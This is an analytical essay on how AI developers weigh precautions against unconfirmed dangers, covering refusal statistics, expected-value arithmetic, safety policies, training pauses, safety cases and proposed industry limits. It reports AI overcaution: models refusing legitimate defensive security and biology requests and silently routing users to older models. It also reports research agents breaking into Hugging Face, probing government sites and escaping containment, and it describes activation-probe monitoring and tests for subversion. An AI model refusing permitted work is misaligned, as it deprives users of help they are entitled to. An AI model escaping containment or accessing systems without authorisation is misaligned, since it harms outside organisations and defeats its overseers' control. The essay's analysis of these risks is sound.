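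People who defend computer systems ask AI systems for much the same things as people who attack them. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) analysed 2,390 real exchanges from a competition in which American students protect live systems against professional attackers. All the requests were for defence, but AI systems refused 12.2 per cent of them outright. They refused 43.8 per cent of requests to make a system more secure and 34.3 per cent of requests to analyse malicious software, but none to read logs. Requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload" were 2.72 times as likely to be refused, even when the student had explained that the work was defensive. Refusals therefore depended heavily on vocabulary that attackers and defenders share. The study did not include attackers, so it can't show how much harm such refusals prevent.

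Biologists had a similar experience with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. According to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, Anthropic at first redirected almost all biology questions to an older, less capable model. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) collected complaints from early July, including one from the physician Derya Unutmaz, who posted a screenshot of a blocked request for the top unanswered questions in cancer research. The product's message described the safeguards as "intentionally broad right now" and said that this let Anthropic offer the model's abilities sooner.

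In August Anthropic loosened the filters and reported that about 85 per cent fewer biology requests went to the older model. That figure does not measure how many dangerous requests now get through. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development, because questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design went to the older model. The company promised to give vetted scientists fuller access.

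Refusals may also lead researchers to use models with fewer safeguards. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes a researcher who asked several models in September about a technique used in clinical metagenomics, which identifies microbes in a patient's sample from their genetic material. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. A molecular biologist graded the replies, giving 75 per cent to the older Opus 5 and 85 per cent each to the open-weight models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at their highest settings. This was one question and one grader, but the refusal did not keep the information from the researcher, who got a good answer elsewhere within minutes.

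The safeguards on Fable 5 also made the model harder to test. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in Anthropic's own applications, an older model answered flagged questions in Fable 5's place. The coding tool Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log rather than in the answer, so independent testers had to search the logs to find out which model they had measured. Such precautions can weaken the evidence about a model when outsiders most need it.

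Anthropic also limited Fable 5's help with developing leading language models, and at first users could not see when these limits applied. After criticism from AI researchers, the company told Fortune (2026) that it would make them visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson said, but warned that users might see more false positives as the company refined its filters. A visible refusal at least lets the user rephrase the request, complain, or use another tool, and it helps the developer count its mistakes.

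Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all offer fuller access to vetted users, according to The Irish Times. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested building on the procedures drug companies use for dangerous materials. Vetting addresses the weakness Campbell found because it relies on who is asking rather than their wording. But it helps large institutions more readily than students or independent researchers, who may have nobody to vouch for them.

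Knowing more about users does not always show what they intend. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that in 2026 Anthropic closed the accounts of several scientists whose work had alarmed it. One had wanted help with a grant proposal on modifying a virus, which can be legitimate research. Anthropic said it could not tell whether the scientists meant harm, and it acted because they had tried to conceal sensitive work.

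## How developers decide to act without confirmed danger

When Anthropic closed those scientists' accounts, it put them at a definite disadvantage to avoid a harm it could not confirm. Developers face the same choice on a larger scale when they restrict a model or stop a training run on suspicion. A short calculation helps to set out the choice, though most of its numbers are guesses.

### Weighing a danger that may not exist

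Let p be the probability that the danger is real, H the harm it would do, r the share of that harm a measure would prevent, and C the cost of the measure. Acting is better than doing nothing if

p × H × r > C

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a model is dangerous. If it is, the harm would be 1,000 (in any unit, such as millions of dollars), and a safeguard that costs 20 would prevent half of it. The safeguard's expected benefit is 0.05 × 1,000 × 0.5 = 25, which is more than its cost. If the chance were 3 per cent, the expected benefit would be only 15, which is less than its cost. The break-even probability is the safeguard's cost divided by the harm it would prevent if the model were dangerous, which is 20/500, or 4 per cent.

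A developer deciding whether to intervene has to weigh blocked users and delayed research, as well as its own spending, against the harm it could prevent, including harm to outsiders. If it counts only a tenth of that harm because the rest would fall on other people, it calculates a benefit of 2.5 instead of 25 and does nothing.

The rule compares a safeguard only with doing nothing. A different safeguard that prevents 40 per cent of the harm and costs 5 would bring a net gain of 15, compared with 5 for the one above. The developer should therefore prefer it, even though it prevents less harm.

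The calculation is least helpful for the gravest harms. If H is 100,000, the break-even probability falls to 0.04 per cent, and nobody can reliably distinguish a 0.04 per cent chance of danger from a 0.01 per cent chance. Almost any precaution then passes the test, so the developer learns more from comparing precautions.

### Waiting for better evidence

Developers can usually wait for more evidence instead of choosing between acting now and never acting. Suppose a safeguard costs 20 and would prevent a harm of 500 that has a 5 per cent chance of being real. Adding it now gains 0.05 × 500 − 20 = 5 on average. Suppose also that a test will show in three months whether the danger is real, no harm can happen before then, and the developer can still add the safeguard afterwards. A developer that waits pays for the safeguard only if the test confirms the danger, so its average gain is 0.05 × (500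 − 20) = 24. Waiting is worth 19 more because it saves the cost of the safeguard in the 95 per cent of cases where there is no danger.

The advantage shrinks if the harm might come before the test result. In the table, a safeguard added after the harm is assumed to prevent none of it.

| Harm | Gain from acting now | Gain from waiting, if no harm comes first | Chance of early harm above which acting now is better |
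|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 24 | 79% |
| 10,000 | 230 | 249 | 8% |
| 100,000 | 2,480 | 2,499 | 0.8% |

Waiting spares a developer at most the burden of the safeguard, which does not grow with the severity of the harm. A developer can therefore reasonably wait for evidence about a moderate danger, even if that evidence may come too late, but not about a catastrophic one. Developers also can't postpone some measures, such as filtering the pretraining data.

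In June 2026 Amodei defended Anthropic's earlier decision to wait. In 2023 and 2024 the company thought that AI might one day help make biological weapons, but it did not know what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. Laws written then could have created pointless duties and missed the main dangers, so Anthropic supported transparency rules instead. Amodei also cites the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that people often cannot anticipate a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily.

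### Who has to prove what

Companies' safety policies mostly avoid this kind of calculation by naming dangerous capabilities in advance and stating which safeguards each one requires. The decision then depends on whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability could open new routes to severe harm, and needs safeguards during development as well. Several companies' policies also set conditions for halting development if safeguards are insufficient, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

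When tests are inconclusive, whether a developer acts depends on where it places the burden of proof. It can add safeguards only once someone has shown the danger, or it can keep them in place until someone has ruled the danger out. Each policy amounts to a cut-off for p. If a developer treats a danger as shown at 90 per cent and as ruled out at 1 per cent, for example, it would leave a model with a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous unrestricted under the first policy and restrict it under the second.

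If the break-even probability is low, because the harm would be great and the measure has few drawbacks, developers have good reason to act until they have ruled the danger out. If it is high, they have reason to wait for proof of danger. But no test can show for certain that a model lacks a capability, so to keep the precaution from continuing forever, developers who act until danger is ruled out have to state how much evidence is enough.

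Google has used a warning level below its danger threshold. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) describe how Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed this "early warning" level for hacking in 2025. They argue that private companies should not decide alone what is safe enough, and that governments, academics and civil society should help set the thresholds.

These policies are rough by the standards of older industries. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) defends that roughness by comparing companies' "if-then commitments", which promise certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain capability, to an early version of a product that its makers release and then improve. Thorough research into AI's risks could take decades, and he thinks early commitments are the best hope of moving faster. He would rather critics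 check how often companies revise their policies than complain about a lack of rigour. This defence is fair, but it also makes it easy for a company to describe a weaker commitment as an improvement.

### Precautions in biology, and a trial of novices

In a *precautionary designation*, a developer treats a model as having reached a danger threshold because it cannot rule out that the model has done so. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its tests had found what the company called "substantially increased risk" in certain parts of the path to a biological weapon, but had not shown that the model could help someone complete the whole path. Anthropic applied stricter protections, known as AI Safety Level 3, which included defences against *universal jailbreaks*, prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. Customers could still use the model, so a fairly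 small probability of danger could justify the protections, which were much less disruptive than withholding the model.

In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user, as having High capability in biology. The company had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but chose to apply the safeguards for that level.

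A randomised trial published by Hong and colleagues in February 2026 found that models from mid-2025 gave novices no significant uplift. The trial assigned a model's help at random, so the groups should otherwise have been much alike. If models of that generation had turned most novices into competent laboratory workers, the trial should have shown it. The result is evidence against a large effect, and better evidence than scores on multiple-choice questions.

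A result that is not statistically significant can still be compatible with a worrying effect, especially when few people succeed. Suppose 5 of 100 people complete a task without a model and 8 of 100 complete it with one. The success rate is 60 per cent higher with the model, but a difference at least this large would appear in about 39 per cent of trials even if the model had no effect.

The trial should still change a developer's estimate. Suppose the developer began with a 5 per cent probability that the models gave novices dangerous help, and that such a trial would miss a real effect 40 per cent of the time and find nothing 95 per cent of the time when there was none. After a trial that finds nothing, the probability falls to about 2.2 per cent. In the example with a harm of 1,000, the expected benefit of the safeguard falls from 25 to 11, below its cost of 20. With a harm of 10,000,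 the benefit falls to about 108, so the safeguard is still worthwhile.

The trial does not show that Anthropic and OpenAI made the wrong decision in 2025. The result came nine months after the release of Claude Opus 4 and seven months after that of ChatGPT agent. To wait for it, the companies would have had to hold the models back or sell them without safeguards. The trial also does not establish how much the models help people with scientific training, or how much later models help novices. However, a company that keeps the same safeguards on the same models after such a result should explain what evidence would persuade it to relax them.

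### Precautions against hacking

OpenAI took the same approach to hacking. Coulton's *OpenAI* (2025) reported in December that the company was planning as though each new model might pose a High risk, adding several layers of safeguards, and training its models to respond safely to harmful requests. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High risk for hacking, again as a precaution.

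OpenAI took 25 days, from 7 August to 1 September, to confirm its suspicion that Astra had Critical hacking ability. This was far shorter than the wait for the biology trial, because hacking tests can run entirely on computers. Waiting is more attractive when evidence arrives quickly, provided that the tests are safe. The July break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test, so OpenAI needed stronger containment before it could safely run the tests that would show whether that containment was necessary.

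### Pausing a training run

Because Astra might be Critical, OpenAI's policy required safeguards during development as well as before release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that in August 2026 the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, while it strengthened its research systems and attacked them to find weaknesses. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August and used smaller runs to test its safeguards and the models' behaviour.

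Waiting was valuable because the company could gather evidence from the smaller runs before taking the riskiest step. That evidence is informative only if the large run behaves like the smaller ones, so the company still needed to monitor the large run closely.

OpenAI's new monitoring system uses probes to check the activations at every token, and passes anything worrying to automated investigators. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false positive. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. The burden of proof falls on the people who want to continue, which is sensible because a short pause does little harm and an escaped agent may do a lot of damage in half an hour. The monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing used to run the models it covers, and the stricter security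 requirements caused what the company called significant costs and delays.

OpenAI paused training in September for the second time in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* links the pause to an escape on 20 September, when a research model found a gap in the filter that controls which internet addresses a program can look up, but NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the escape to 2 September. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning on 1 October, with internet access barred for training its most advanced models. By then it was reacting to failures it had observed, and it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Its August measures had also followed an incident,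 the break-in at Hugging Face, so neither pause is a pure example of acting on a forecast.

### Safety cases for training

A pause needs a rule for when it can end. One option is to require a *safety case*, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to development, including training, fine-tuning and release. The developer must then argue that it is safe to continue, even if nobody has shown a danger.

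OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documents before any leading run of reinforcement learning continues. It describes full safety cases as an aspiration, because new abilities make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express lists the main guidelines:

- remove tasks that reward cheating, and penalise models that exploit them;
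- measure how often models recognise that someone is testing them, and set levels that would block further training;
- keep automated graders from seeing a model's chain of thought;
- use saved copies of the model to attack the systems meant to contain it;
- store records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter;
- monitor runs live, with alerts that can pause a run automatically.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not later use of the model inside or outside the company. They also describe good practice more than they set a standard of proof, so a developer could follow all of them and still not know how many unexplained alarms should stop a training run.

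*Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November 2026, gives a fuller account. A model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before release. During research, when OpenAI is least sure how a model will behave, it relies mostly on containment and monitoring. Groups of its strongest models keep trying to reach the internet or contact agents they should not have access to. OpenAI says it has held back GPT-6.1 Astra under these stricter requirements.

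Outsiders have begun to check part of this work. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, as thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, recounts. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside the company for four months to assess four claims:

1. Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers.
2. Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
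3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

The third claim in the safety case depends heavily on the fourth, because a clean record means little if monitors would have missed an attempt. If the case needed all four claims, and each had an independent 95 per cent chance of being true, the case would have only about an 81 per cent chance of holding.

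OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a removal affects its conclusions. According to thezvi, Apollo's access still falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Under OpenAI's framework, a group of internal safety leaders makes recommendations and the company's leadership makes the final decision. At Google, internal councils decide how to respond, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans*.

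### The case against stopping alone

A developer that stops while its rivals continue may prevent little harm. Suppose rivals will soon release models with the same dangerous ability, so that 80 per cent of the harm will happen whatever the developer does. A safeguard that prevents half of the rest then has an r of 0.1 instead of 0.5, and the expected benefit in the original example falls from 25 to 5, below the safeguard's cost of 20. A pause could even increase the total harm if it also lets a less careful company take the lead.

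OpenAI and Anthropic both take competitors into account in their safety policies. OpenAI's framework says it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, judge that overall risk will not rise meaningfully, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

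Anthropic's change has some logic, but it makes a pause least likely when competition is closest, which is also when companies are under the most pressure to cut corners. If every company reasons this way, all of them may continue even though each would prefer that everyone stopped.

The argument from rivals is strong for misuse of an ability that attackers could get from another company's model, but weak for accidents in a developer's own laboratory. The speed of OpenAI's rivals did not determine whether its agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, and better containment at OpenAI might have prevented the break-in. Developers therefore have reason to secure their own training runs even if they can't persuade anyone else to.

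Developers that slow down lose ground to competitors, but how much is hard to measure. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's August slowdown with faster work at Meta. On 30 November, Anthropic said it would begin pretraining its next model in January instead of November, a delay of six weeks or more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. But he thinks companies now need to slow down enough to develop advanced AI safely. He argues that a company can start a "race to the top" by showing that careful practices are possible, because job candidates and customers then press its rivals to match them.

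WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei considers a six-week delay substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It also reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If so, a six-week delay gives up about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have a year earlier.

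Anthropic took this step without an incident or a credible concern about one, which makes it a clearer case of acting in advance than either of OpenAI's pauses, but also harder to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see when pretraining starts. Anthropic alone will decide when its security and alignment are good enough, and its products kept coming out on schedule. The blog accepts that something was probably postponed, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock-market filing of 26 October, where a false statement carries legal risk. The filing is reasonable evidence that the delay happened, but not that it made the next model safer.

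In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi questions the race to the top because, by racing to lead on safety, Anthropic also races to build more powerful systems and encourages others to do both. He argues that this is a bad trade if the industry's best practices are still inadequate. He also notes that Amodei promises to stop if Anthropic concludes that it can't build AI safely, but doesn't explain how the company would find that out.

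### Limits that apply to everyone

A shared rule would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of stopping alone. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits that no developer would cross until people could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* notes that he did not say what the first limit should be. OpenAI adopted the idea on 30 November and cited the disadvantage caused by its September pause as a reason for common standards, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

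The company would base the limits partly on *perplexity*, which is e raised to the power of the average loss. A model with a loss of 0.69 has a perplexity of 2, so it is about as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better predictions. To pass the first limit, a developer would mainly have to show that it could reliably monitor a model's behaviour. A lack of evidence that its monitoring worked would be enough to justify stopping, even without evidence of danger.

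Perplexity has serious weaknesses for this purpose. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Pachocki himself acknowledges that its values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures. Average loss is a poor guide to individual abilities, so developers would have to rely heavily on other evaluations.

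Amodei's proposals rely on law instead of agreement. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out five principles for companies at or near the leading edge. These companies would have to assess risks when they start training a new model and when they begin using it internally, as well as before release. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test and audit the models. Independent evaluators would get access similar to an employee's. Authorities could block training or release if a model's safety did not match its capabilities.

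The remaining principle would require a company to wait about 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model before using it to improve the next generation, and the authorities could extend the wait. The aim is to prevent a cycle in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, during which it can still use new models for safety and security research. Tech Trenches points out that the company itself decides which research counts as safety work. Even full compliance prevents harm only if people use the time to run tests that could lead them to stop.

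thezvi supports requiring risk assessments but doubts that anyone could write the requirement so that an unwilling company would find it hard to evade. OpenAI's proposal has a similar gap, since it leaves open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do. Legislation would have to get past President Donald Trump, who has opposed broad restrictions on AI development. Still, Business Standard expects the Democrats' gains in the November elections to renew efforts in Congress to set safety rules.
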